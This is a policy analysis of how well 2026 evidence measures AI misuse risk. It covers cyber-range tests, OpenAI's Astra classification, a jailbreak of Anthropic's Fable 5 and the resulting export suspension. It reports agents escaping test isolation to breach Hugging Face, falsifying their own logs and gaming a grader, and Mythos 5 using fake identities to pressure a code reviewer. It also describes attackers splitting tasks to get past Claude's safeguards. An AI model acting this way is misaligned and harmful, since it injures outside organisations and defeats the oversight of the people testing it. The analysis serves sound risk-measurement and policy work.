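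The evidence fits modest help from the 2025 models better than it fits no help or a transformation. The 2026 models probably help more, but nobody has measured how much. The forecasters expected only 7% of the group using AI to finish if Active Site repeated its trial in 2026. They said that if 25% finished, compared with 5% of a group using the internet alone, they would raise their estimate of the yearly epidemic risk from 0.3% to 0.7%.

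A repeat of the same size would almost certainly detect a rise to 25%. To have an 80% chance of detecting only a doubling of the odds, it would need roughly 320 people in each group, about four times as many as before. The 2025 trial cost $1.9 million, and Righetti thinks skilled staff are harder to find than money. He suggests running such trials every six months and testing several models together, since adding a model costs little once the participants are recruited.

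## The evidence on cyberattacks and unauthorized actions by AI agents

Testers can measure hacking more directly than weapon-making, because an AI agent can carry out a whole attack by itself on a network built for the test. Active Site's biology trial took eight weeks and covered only parts of the weapon-making process. A simulated cyberattack needs no volunteers, and testers can repeat it for each new model. AI agents have also broken into real computer systems, so officials can compare test results with real incidents.

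### An attack in 32 steps

UK AISI built The Last Ones, a *cyber range*, which is a mock network for practising attacks. It imitates a company's network, and the agent has to steal sensitive data from a protected internal database. The attack takes 32 steps, which *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups into nine milestones. The agent must explore the network, exploit weaknesses, steal login details and move from one machine to the next. UK AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours.

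In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish a multi-step cyber test, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. In May, UK AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished the test in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

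Ten attempts leave a lot of uncertainty. If *p* is a model's true chance of finishing, the usual 95% interval for 3 successes in 10 runs between the values of *p* that solve these two equations:

chance of 3 or more successes = 2.5%, which gives p ≈ 7%

chance of 3 or fewer successes = 2.5%, which gives p ≈ 65%

For 6 successes in 10, the interval is about 26% to 88%. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, luck alone would produce a gap this large about 37% of the time. An official can therefore be confident that Mythos Preview can finish the range, but not that the May version is twice as reliable as the April one.

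About 100 attempts would narrow the interval to roughly ten percentage points either side of the estimate. They would cost about $8,500, based on UK AISI's figure of $85 for a long simulated attack with Opus 4.5. Newer models may cost more, but this is still a small amount to spend for better evidence about a model the government is considering restricting.

The results probably understate what the models can do. UK AISI allowed each attempt up to 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview was still improving as it approached that limit. The April version also failed a second range, Cooling Tower, which includes the kind of computers that run industrial equipment. But it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the test provided little evidence about whether it could attack the equipment. The May version of the same model finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, so a government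 that tested only the April version would have had an outdated result within weeks.

### When somebody is defending the network

The ranges are easier to attack than many real networks. As in the Kimi K3 test, the agent starts with access to the network and no defenders are watching. It also faces no penalty for setting off alarms. UK AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can at least attack small, weakly defended company networks once it has access, but the institute cannot say whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

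A simple calculation shows how much a defender might matter. Suppose that at each of the 32 steps, the defenders have a 5% chance of noticing the attack and stopping it. The chance of getting through all the steps unnoticed is then

0.95³² ≈ 19%

A model that finishes 60% of its attacks on the undefended range would finish about 12% on the defended one. If the defenders had only a 1% chance of stopping an attack at each step, the model would finish about 43%. These figures assume that the model behaves the same way on both ranges, but a model with a reason to avoid alarms might attack more quietly.

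The same test result could therefore mean a modest danger to a bank with a security team and a serious one to a clinic without security staff. UK AISI plans to build ranges with active monitoring and real-time responses to attacks. Testers could then measure the effect of those defences instead of assuming it.

### How fast the tasks are getting longer

UK AISI also uses shorter tasks that each test a specific hacking skill. It estimates the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes 80% of the time, a stricter standard than METR's 50%. By this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5 could handle tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. In November 2025, UK AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months. Over a year, those rates imply growth by factors of

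2^(12/8) ≈ 2.8 and 2^(12/4.7) ≈ 5.9

UK AISI doesn't know whether Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which exceeded both trends, are exceptions or the beginning of a faster one.

The research firm Lyptus Research reached a similar conclusion using different tasks and ten professional security experts. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports the firm's estimate that task length has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, compared with every 9.8 months since 2019. Two independent estimates are stronger evidence of fast progress than one, but the exact rate is still uncertain. Over two years, task length would grow 8-fold with a doubling time of 8 months and 34-fold with a doubling time of 4.7 months.

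UK AISI's estimate doesn't depend much on any single model, since leaving one out changes the February figure only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The choice of tasks is a bigger weakness. Only six tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, the longest takes 12 hours, and UK AISI has few human timings for these six. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so the test can't show how much harder a task would have to be before the model began to fail.

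UK AISI makes the test harder by limiting each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, one-fortieth of the limit on the ranges. Without this limit, the best models succeed too often for UK AISI to calculate a time horizon. The limit makes it possible to compare models over time, but results with more computing are a better guide to what a well-funded attacker could do.

### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

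A developer has to decide how to respond to such results before it releases a model. OpenAI classifies its models' cyber capabilities as High or Critical when they pass certain thresholds. A High model removes bottlenecks that currently limit cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* says the company will not deploy such a model until it has sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI has no plans to release it.

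A model reaches Critical if it can find *zero-days*, flaws the software's maker doesn't know about, and turn them into working attacks on "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention. It also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

OpenAI first treated a model as High in February 2026. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra, a model it was still developing. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet its stricter security rules. As developers had done with biology in 2025, OpenAI took this precaution before it had established that the model was dangerous.

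OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the additional evidence the company had by 1 September. Astra scored 100% on a benchmark for turning known flaws into attacks, but OpenAI worried that the model might have seen some answers in training. The company therefore built another test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on it than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and during the test it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts then had Astra examine a browser and an operating system, both well protected. It found unknown flaws in both and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI concluded that Astra was Critical.

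The expert tests are the best part of this evidence, because Astra couldn't have memorised flaws that nobody knew about. OpenAI's definition requires success against "many" critical systems, but its announcement describes two, a browser and an operating system. Concluding that Astra could succeed against many was a reasonable judgement, since a model that can break into two difficult targets can probably break into others, and waiting for a longer list would have further delayed safeguards. But OpenAI made that judgement itself, with advice from an internal group of its leaders. The government could use its classified cyber benchmark to check it independently.

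### An espionage campaign with Claude

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that attackers had used its model Claude in an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations and had broken into a small number of them. The company believed that the Chinese state sponsored the attackers. They got past Claude's safeguards by dividing the work into innocent-looking tasks and pretending to be a security firm testing its clients' defences.

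Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, while people made a few important decisions in each attack. Claude also made mistakes, such as inventing login details and presenting public information as secret.

This is direct evidence that a capable group found a frontier model useful enough to build an operation around it. It doesn't show how much the model increased the group's chance of success. State hackers also break into organisations without AI, and nobody knows how many of the 30 this group would have got into without Claude. If it would have got into the same small number, Claude saved the attackers labour, which they could have used to attack more targets. In the formula for added harm, the model would then mostly have raised the number of attempts.

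Anthropic could investigate the campaign because the attackers used its servers, which gave it a record of their activity. It would have had no such record if they had run a downloaded model on their own computers.

### The Hugging Face breach

In the best-documented break-in of 2026, AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, with no human attacker involved. In July, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable internal model that it did not intend to release. It had switched off some safeguards and tried to isolate the agents from the internet. OpenAI says that, starting on 8 July, agents exploited a flaw in an internal software service to get online. They then found login details that people had left exposed on the internet and used them to attack Hugging Face. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into parts of the company's production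 systems and downloaded four private collections of code.

OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July and connected it to the breach the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company had missed earlier warning signs. In May, agents began leaving notes for one another in the same software service. In late June, a security alert led staff to agents using the service to communicate and to reach other systems, but the staff on call advised that the test did not need to be stopped. In early July, the agents' activity knocked the service offline. OpenAI made repairs and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, a day before agents got online again.

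An official waiting for evidence of harm would have had none until 11 July. Two months earlier, the company had evidence that agents were getting around their restrictions, but no one outside the company did.

Two METR researchers and one from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared message board. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

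Because of a mistake in the test, many of these agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. They looked for ways to fool the program that marked their work, and METR thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that program worked. Some agents acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway. Agents also tried to falsify the records of their own actions. About 7% of the records METR evaluated contained at least one successful falsification, though all the falsifications were small.

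METR's account is more independent than OpenAI's, but it has limits. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, although METR says nothing removed was important to the conclusions, except where noted. The investigators had more than a thousand very long records to examine and left much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. The exact counts are less certain than the main events, which are well established.

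### UK AISI's 122 runs

On 28 July, two weeks after the breach, UK AISI discovered that agents in one of its own tests had been targeting real people and organisations. The test was a hacking challenge, which AISI had run 122 times with seven models. It later counted 19 actions outside the test's limits, across 10 of those runs. AISI's *Incident Report* attributes 17 of them to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two to GPT-5.6 Sol.

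In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project. It created fake identities and used them to pressure a volunteer who reviewed changes to the project. The reviewer refused the code, and UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. Nobody had instructed the agent to deceive people or prohibited it from doing so.

UK AISI had deliberately given these agents internet access, so they had not escaped. It had also switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In some runs, faulty instructions led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the challenge within the rules. This may have encouraged it to break the rules, but some agents broke them even with correct instructions.

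UK AISI isn't sure when the agent understood that its actions were real. Anthropic faced the same question after its models broke into outside systems during tests that it had mistakenly left connected to the internet. It first reported that the models had believed they were in a simulation, because they had written this in their reasoning. Anthropic now considers that claim too strong. When researchers reran part of Mythos 5's attack with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model still took harmful actions and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

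### Why a few cases don't give a rate

The July incidents prove that AI agents can attack real organisations without being told to. Estimating how often they do so also requires a count of all the runs and a description of their conditions.

UK AISI published its total number of runs, which allows a first estimate of how often agents took unsanctioned actions. They did so in nine of 43 runs with Mythos 5 (21%, with a 95% interval of about 10% to 36%) and one of 35 runs with GPT-5.6 Sol (3%, with a 95% interval of about 0.1% to 15%). These intervals assume that the runs were independent, but one agent left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. Most of the unsanctioned actions came from one long line of activity, so the true uncertainty is larger than these intervals show.

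The problem is worse for the Hugging Face breach. METR says OpenAI launched "tens of thousands" of agents. The 700 that joined the attack would be about 3.5% of 20,000 agents, or about 0.8% of 90,000. The agents recruited one another, so neither percentage is the chance that a new agent would attack somebody. If the first few had never found a way to communicate, perhaps none would have attacked Hugging Face. So when we estimate how often such breaches occur, the 700 agents count as something closer to one event than to 700 separate events.

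Anthropic's search shows how much the choice of total matters. It first examined about 141,000 records of cyber tests in which Claude might have reached the internet. It found three incidents, which involved six runs. It later discovered that the search had missed some records, and these contained a fourth incident with one more run. It then searched about 481 million records of many kinds and found no other cases as serious. The possible rates are

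6 / 141,000 ≈ 1 in 23,500

7 / 481,000,000 ≈ 1 in 69 million

The second rate is about 3,000 times lower, mainly because it includes a huge number of runs in which the model had no reason or opportunity to attack anyone. Anthropic also simulated one situation that had led to an attack, a hacking challenge that could not be solved within the permitted network. In the simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

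All these figures can be correct, because such behaviour may be extremely rare overall and common in a particular kind of faulty test. An official deciding whether hospitals may use a model needs the rate for the work hospitals would give it, which none of these figures provides. The 80% figure can be more useful for deciding how developers should run hacking tests, because it applies to the situation a rule would cover.

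Tests of a model's tendency to break rules can also give conflicting results. After the breach, OpenAI built a test that tempted models to attack the security systems around a difficult task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to attack them in 56% of the tests that simulated the original benchmark, while Astra never did. OpenAI called Astra its "most aligned model to date."

Four weeks later, UK AISI reported that Astra carried out unauthorized supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker tampers with software that others rely on, more often than earlier OpenAI models. According to TNW, Astra did this in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra may be less prone than earlier models to one kind of unauthorized action but more prone to another. OpenAI had also built its own test around an incident it already knew about, so UK AISI's result is probably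 the better guide to situations that OpenAI hadn't prepared for.

Restrictions on release would have done little to prevent the July incidents, which all happened during tests. OpenAI never planned to release the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face, and Executive Order 14409 provides for government access only before a company gives a model to outside partners. The evidence on unauthorized actions therefore mainly supports rules about how companies and governments test powerful models, such as keeping the tests off the internet. The evidence on deliberate attacks, like the espionage campaign, is more relevant to who should be allowed to use a model after release.

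### Finding flaws to fix them

Agents that can find software flaws for attackers can also find them for the people who maintain the software. OpenAI is telling the maintainers about the two previously unknown flaws that Astra found in its benchmark test. UK AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes how the institute's engineers used frontier models to look for mistakes in the set-up of their own cloud systems. UK AISI also says defenders have reported significant advances in finding flaws with recent models.

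These reports show that the models are useful to defenders, but a flaw found is not the same as an attack prevented. Suppose attackers and defenders are searching for the same flaw, and let *a* and *d* be the speeds at which they search. If either side could come across it at any moment, the chance that the attackers find it first is

a / (a + d)

This is 50% when attackers and defenders are equally fast, and it stays there if a new model makes both three times as fast. If only the defenders have the model, it falls to 25%. That drop is the best argument for giving trusted defenders early access, though the advantage lasts only until attackers get a similar model.

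Defenders who find a flaw first still have to get the repair to everyone who uses the software. Suppose attackers usually need 30 days to turn a published repair into a working attack. A hospital that installs the repair in 20 days is safe, but if a model cuts the attackers' time to 2 days, the same hospital is exposed for 18 days. GLM-5.3's working attacks on Firefox show that this danger is real. A model can therefore help software companies and still leave their slower customers worse off.

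Hardly anyone has measured which effect is larger. Researchers would need data from before and after the new models arrived on how many attacks succeed, how long organisations take to install security patches, and how much they lose. Even a rise in successful attacks wouldn't show that AI caused it, because criminals may have become more active for other reasons.

If more organisations qualify for an early-access programme than it can admit at first, officials could measure the effect of access by choosing the first group by lottery and comparing it with those still waiting. The number of serious flaws each organisation repaired, and how quickly, would give a clearer result within months than the number of break-ins, which would probably be too rare to compare. If 10% of organisations without access suffered a break-in in a year and access halved that rate, two groups of 100 would have about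 ten and five break-ins, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

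## What it costs to wait and to act too soon

A lottery for early access would take months to show whether a new model helps defenders, and a laboratory trial usually takes longer. Until the results arrive, officials must either leave the model on the market or restrict it. Both choices have drawbacks, and officials can work out which is worse with a simple calculation.

### A worked example

As an illustration, suppose people could misuse a model to cause $100 billion of damage. Officials think the yearly chance of this is either 1% or 5%, and consider the two equally likely. A restriction would eliminate the danger but cost lawful users $2 billion a year. An eight-month study would show which estimate is right.

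Without a restriction, the average loss is $1 billion a year if the chance is 1% and $5 billion if it is 5%. Until the study is finished, the best estimate is the midpoint, $3 billion a year. The costs below are in billions of dollars over T years.

If officials restrict the model for good, they pay 2 every year:

2T

If they wait for the study, they lose an average of 3 × 2/3 = 2 while it runs. If it then finds a chance of 1%, they leave the model alone and lose 1 a year. If it finds 5%, they restrict the model and pay 2 a year. That averages 1.5 a year for the remaining time, so the total is

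2 + 1.5 × (T − 2/3) = 1.5T + 1

If they restrict the model during the study and then choose, they pay 2 × 2/3 ≈ 1.33 while it runs, and the total is

1.33 + 1.5 × (T − 2/3) ≈ 1.5T + 0.33

Waiting is cheaper than permanent restriction only over periods longer than two years, when 1.5T + 1 is less than 2T, where T is the period in years. Temporary restriction is always about $0.67 billion cheaper than waiting.

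The order changes if the restriction costs $4 billion a year. After the study, officials then lose 1 a year or pay 4, an average of 2.5. Waiting costs

2 + 2.5 × (T − 2/3) ≈ 2.5T + 0.33

and temporary restriction costs

4 × 2/3 + 2.5 × (T − 2/3) = 2.5T + 1

so waiting is now cheaper.

| Policy | Restriction at $2 billion a year | Over five years | Restriction at $4 billion a year | Over five years |
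|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never restrict | 3T | 15 | 3T | 15 |
| Restrict for good | 2T | 10 | 4T | 20 |
| Wait, then choose | 1.5T + 1 | 8.5 | 2.5T + 0.33 | 12.8 |
| Restrict during the study, then choose | 1.5T + 0.33 | 7.8 | 2.5T + 1 | 13.5 |

Waiting and temporary restriction differ only while the study is running. A restriction prevents $3 billion of expected damage a year during that time, so it is worth imposing if it costs less than that per year. A longer study increases the total difference between the two policies but doesn't change which is better.

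In both versions, finishing the study saves half a billion dollars a year, because officials no longer have to act on an average of two very different risks. Each year's savings are hundreds of times the cost of Active Site's laboratory trial.

### What the example assumes

The study in the example is never wrong. Suppose instead that it gives the right answer three times out of four. If it reports a chance of 1%, the expected loss is

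0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 5 = 2

billion dollars a year, exactly what the cheaper restriction costs. Officials would do no better by lifting the restriction than by keeping it, and if the study reported 5% they would keep it anyway. A study that is right 75% of the time would therefore be worthless to them.

The example also assumes that the restriction prevents all the damage. If it prevented only half, because attackers could download a similar model, it would save $1.5 billion a year during the study and cost $2 billion, so waiting would be better. At that cost, a temporary restriction has to prevent at least two-thirds of the damage to be worthwhile. On the other hand, the example assumes that officials who wait can still restrict the model later, which they can't do if the developer publishes the weights in the meantime.

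Finally, officials lift the restriction as soon as the study shows that it isn't needed. Suppose that, with probability *q*, they keep it anyway. An unneeded restriction costs $1 billion a year more than it saves, and the study finds the lower risk half the time, so over five years this adds an average of

0.5 × q × (5 − 2/3) ≈ 2.2q

billion dollars. Temporary restriction was ahead of waiting by only $0.67 billion, so it loses its advantage if q is more than about 31%. An expiry date would make q smaller, because officials would have to act to keep the restriction instead of acting to end it.

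### Studies take months and models change in weeks

Active Site ran its trial in the summer of 2025 and published the results in February 2026. Meanwhile, the leading model on Epoch AI's index of general capabilities was changing about every seven weeks. At that rate, the lead would change about five times during an eight-month study.

The growth in what models can do is a better guide to how quickly a result goes out of date than a change of leader, which can be trivial because two companies may swap first place by a point. At the rate UK AISI estimated in February 2026, the length of cyber tasks that models can complete more than triples in eight months. No comparable figure exists for how much models help with laboratory work.

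Some findings stay useful longer than others. If a trial shows that an old model helps novices a great deal, a newer one with similar safeguards probably does too, so officials can act on the result even if it is late. A finding that the old model hardly helps is much weaker evidence about newer models. Late evidence is therefore a better reason to impose a restriction than to rule one out. The results for volunteers who had only the internet should also stay useful for a while, although ordinary internet use increasingly includes AI.

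Cyber tests are faster. Testers can give several models the same code and compare the answers, often within a day, to learn whether one model finds a software flaw that the others can't. That was the main factual question when the Commerce Department restricted two of Anthropic's models in June 2026.

### The order of 12 June

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 has fewer and went only to a small group of partners who use it to defend software. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers found prompts that got past Fable 5's safeguards and led it to identify software flaws. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

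Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly met soon afterwards with White House officials, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The officials decided to stop access, and President Trump approved the decision, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*. David Sacks says the administration first asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused.

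Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon. It required a licence before any foreign national anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either model. The company couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The letter applied "until further notice" and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

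### The legal authority

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which Commerce sends privately to notify a company that it now needs a licence for a certain export. These letters take effect at once, with no public comment. Commerce has sent them fairly regularly to companies that sell chips to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

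The letter cited a regulation on exports to military-intelligence users from certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. It also cited a part of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the choice of regulation odd, because the order also covered people from every other country. The order required a licence for a Canadian engineer repairing a hospital's software in Toronto as well as for a Russian intelligence officer.

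It is also unclear whether using a model counts as an export. If a company gives controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States, the law can treat this as an export to that person's home country. But someone who uses Fable 5 sends a prompt and receives an answer, without seeing the model's weights or source code. Commerce has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. It could still argue that access to a model is an export because users can collect the model's answers and train a copy on them. According to the Harvard essay, this probably wouldn't be enough, because the rules don't treat giving a foreign national in the United States the machine-readable version of a program as an export, even though people can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

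Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, is more sympathetic to the government. He considers the authority plausible, partly because a model's answers might be controlled technology if they contain information that people need to build or use tools for cyberattacks. But he points out that the House passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that existing law doesn't clearly cover it.

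Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that no other department had reviewed the order and that the law didn't require it, according to S&P Global (2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments would have a say in an ordinary licence application.

### The evidence the government gave

Freifeld reports for Reuters that Lutnick warned of an unacceptable risk that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries would obtain the models. That warning describes a danger but includes no evidence for it. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the letter contained no details of the concern and that officials had presented only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak.

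Sacks said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic said the jailbreak had revealed a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could find. Amazon's warning deserves some weight because the company is a major investor in Anthropic and had little to gain from a ban. But even if Amazon's findings show that the safeguards failed, that doesn't establish that the failure was dangerous.

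When Representative Pramila Jayapal asked Kessler in July about Jassy's reported warning, he said the order was based on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". Asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI. That answer is hard to reconcile with Transformer's report that CAISI's evaluations had little influence on the decision.

Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House had already asked for that analysis. In a letter of 18 June (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026), they requested the technical evaluations behind the order and the criteria for lifting it. They also asked whether other public models had the same capability and whether the department had tested them all against the same standard.

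### What testers found during the suspension

Anthropic reports that several less capable models, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws as Fable 5. Every model it tested, even its small Haiku 4.5, could also write the code that demonstrated the attack. If so, the bypass added almost nothing to what an attacker could already do, and a ban on Fable 5 would have prevented almost none of the harm from such an attack.

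Anthropic had an interest in this result, but others who knew about Amazon's findings reached similar conclusions. Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security, read the report and said the prompts supported defensive work, not mass exploitation of the model. She got the report from Anthropic, so her view isn't fully independent. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, spoke to technical staff involved in the dispute and told Axios that the problem didn't seem unique to Anthropic's models (*Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*, 2026).

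These comparisons cover only what Amazon reported. Because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, a jailbreak that removed all the safeguards would give the public Mythos 5's much greater hacking ability. Anthropic said nobody had found such a universal jailbreak, but it expected somebody eventually would. Officials could reasonably have worried that Amazon's prompts could be developed into a more serious jailbreak. To test that, they would have had to try extending the bypass to more dangerous tasks. Anthropic says the technique did not unlock any capability unique to Mythos-level models.

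### Why access returned

Commerce relaxed the order in stages. On 26 June it let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to more than 100 approved American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Lutnick had concluded that appropriate safeguards were in place once his department had evaluated the "diversion risks", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June, 18 days after the order, Commerce lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

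Mythos 5 came back first in the staged return, which is a little surprising because the reported problem was with Fable 5's safeguards and Mythos 5 has fewer of them. The order makes sense if officials were mainly concerned about who had access, because they could approve each Mythos 5 customer but not each member of the public.

Anthropic had by then trained a new *classifier*, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. The company says the classifier stops the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. CAISI researchers tested the old and new safeguards and, in Anthropic's words, agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If this describes CAISI's view accurately, it supports lifting the order but weakens the case for having imposed it, since the old safeguards were strong too.

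Lutnick's letter withdrawing the controls emphasised Anthropic's promises more than test results. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity. Lutnick also wrote publicly that the government had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. Four weeks earlier, Executive Order 14409 had ruled out mandatory preclearance under its testing scheme.

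### Whether the suspension was worth its cost

Dilyn Loveless, an export lawyer, gives the best short defence of the order in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* (2026). Loveless argues that if officials think a jailbreak could give foreigners dangerous capabilities, the cautious course is to stop access and settle the technical merits afterwards. This is the temporary restriction in the worked example, which was cheaper than waiting when it cost $2 billion a year.

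But the example charges for a restriction by the year, and much of the cost of this one came from its suddenness. Businesses that had built products on the models lost them on a Friday evening. One of them, a litigation-technology company called Legion, sued the government on 23 June (The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026)). With the example's figures, restricting a model for a three-day test instead of waiting would save only

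(3 − 2) × 3 / 365 ≈ 0.008

billion dollars, or about $8 million. If the sudden withdrawal caused more than $8 million of disruption, it would have been better to run the test first. Commerce could have had testers try Amazon's prompts on other models over a weekend. The case for stopping access first would be stronger if attackers had already been using the bypass, because they could collect many flaws in three days, but the published accounts of Amazon's findings don't mention any attackers.

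The suspension also affected defenders. Nearly 150 security leaders signed the *Open Letter on Transparent AI Cyber Protections*, which Stamos organised. They argued that a model must recognise insecure code to write secure code, and that Chinese open-weight models were only months behind. They accepted that the government might regulate models if it based the rules on scientific evaluations and gave companies time to fix problems. Many of them work for companies that use or sell such tools, but their point about defenders is sound, because an engineer without the best tool for 18 days finds fewer flaws, and attackers can still use models they have downloaded.

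Kessler told the committee that companies now know his bureau can limit their models if they don't follow the voluntary testing scheme, and he described this lasting effect as an advantage. It may well persuade more developers to submit models for testing. It could also lead them to remove abilities that defenders need, as some of the security experts feared, because the order didn't indicate which abilities were acceptable.

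*White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that the White House also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to approved partners. Officials were evidently worried about more than one company. But they left GPT-5.5 on the market, even though it could reportedly do everything Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to do.

### How far the order was evidence-led

The order responded to evidence that users could get past Fable 5's safeguards, which Anthropic later confirmed. But the public record doesn't support the order's other factual premises. The order assumed that the bypass gave users abilities they couldn't get elsewhere, and the published tests contradict this. The government has offered no public evidence that foreign military-intelligence services were likely to use the models, or that they would have been worse off without them. Lutnick's letter didn't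 state these assumptions or explain what finding would end the restriction.

The decision to lift it was closer to the standard. By then Anthropic had changed the safeguard, government researchers had reportedly tested it, and Commerce had evaluated the risk of diversion. But outsiders know about the safeguard tests mainly from Anthropic, and they can't tell whether the test results or the company's promises influenced the decision more.

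Officials may have had secret intelligence that would change this judgement. A court can sometimes check for this by examining the government's records. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) calls the administrative record for the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk "slim". That was a different decision, so the ruling can't show what Commerce knew in June. If Commerce has a test in which the bypass gave users something that GPT-5.5 could not, it could publish the result without revealing the prompts.

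## What monitoring and reporting would supply

The officials who restricted Fable 5 assumed that foreign intelligence services were likely to exploit its jailbreak. To check that, they would have needed, before the dispute began, records of who tries to misuse these models and how often. Developers hold most of those records and can keep them private. No federal law or regulation requires AI companies to tell the government about safety incidents or dangerous capabilities, according to *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, an article in the Slovenian newspaper Delo.

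### Who holds the missing data

Nine kinds of data would replace much of the guesswork in the formula for added harm. How often officials need each kind depends on how fast it changes and how soon somebody has to act on it.

| Data | Who holds it | How often | Decision it would inform | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests before release | Developers, CAISSI, UK AISI | Every major model | Whether to restrict or stage a release | Repeat a sample of the tests independently |
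| Tests of models used only inside companies | Developers | Every three months, and after a jump in ability | How closely to guard and supervise the model | Outside evaluators with access to internal systems |
| Test conditions and failures | Whoever ran the test | With every result | How far to trust a score | Read a sample of logs; rerun with another harness |
| Misuse attempts detected | Developers, cloud companies | Monthly; at once if serious | Whether attackers are turning to a model | Plant test accounts; compare with police and intelligence cases |
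| Incidents and near misses, with total runs | Developers, outside testers | Within 72 hours if serious; monthly totals | Whether to stop a kind of test or use | Audit random logs; compare with reports from victims and staff |
| Large computing clusters | Developers, cloud companies | Every three months | Whom to test next, and when | Chip sales, electricity use, satellite images |
| Attempts to steal models | Developers, data centres | Within 72 hours | How strongly to protect weights | Government teams that try to break in |
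| Foreign capabilities | Intelligence agencies; CAISSI for downloadable models | Monthly, and at each major release | Export controls; how long a restriction stays useful | Compare secret estimates with models released later |
| Defenders' patching and losses | Companies, insurers, CISA | Monthly for patching, yearly for losses | Who gets early access, and for how long | Scan the internet for unrepaired software; compare insurance claims |

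Misuse records would help officials estimate the number of attempts, which they know least about. Developers miss some attempts, so the raw count is too low, but testers can estimate how many are missed. If the government used 50 accounts to ask for attack code in realistic ways and the developer caught 30 of them, the developer would probably catch about 60% of similar attempts. If it had detected 600 attempts, the total would be about 1,000, with a plausible range of roughly 800 to 1,300. Skilled attackers may hide better than the testers do, and the estimate would leave out people who run a downloaded model at home, but it would still be much better than a guess.

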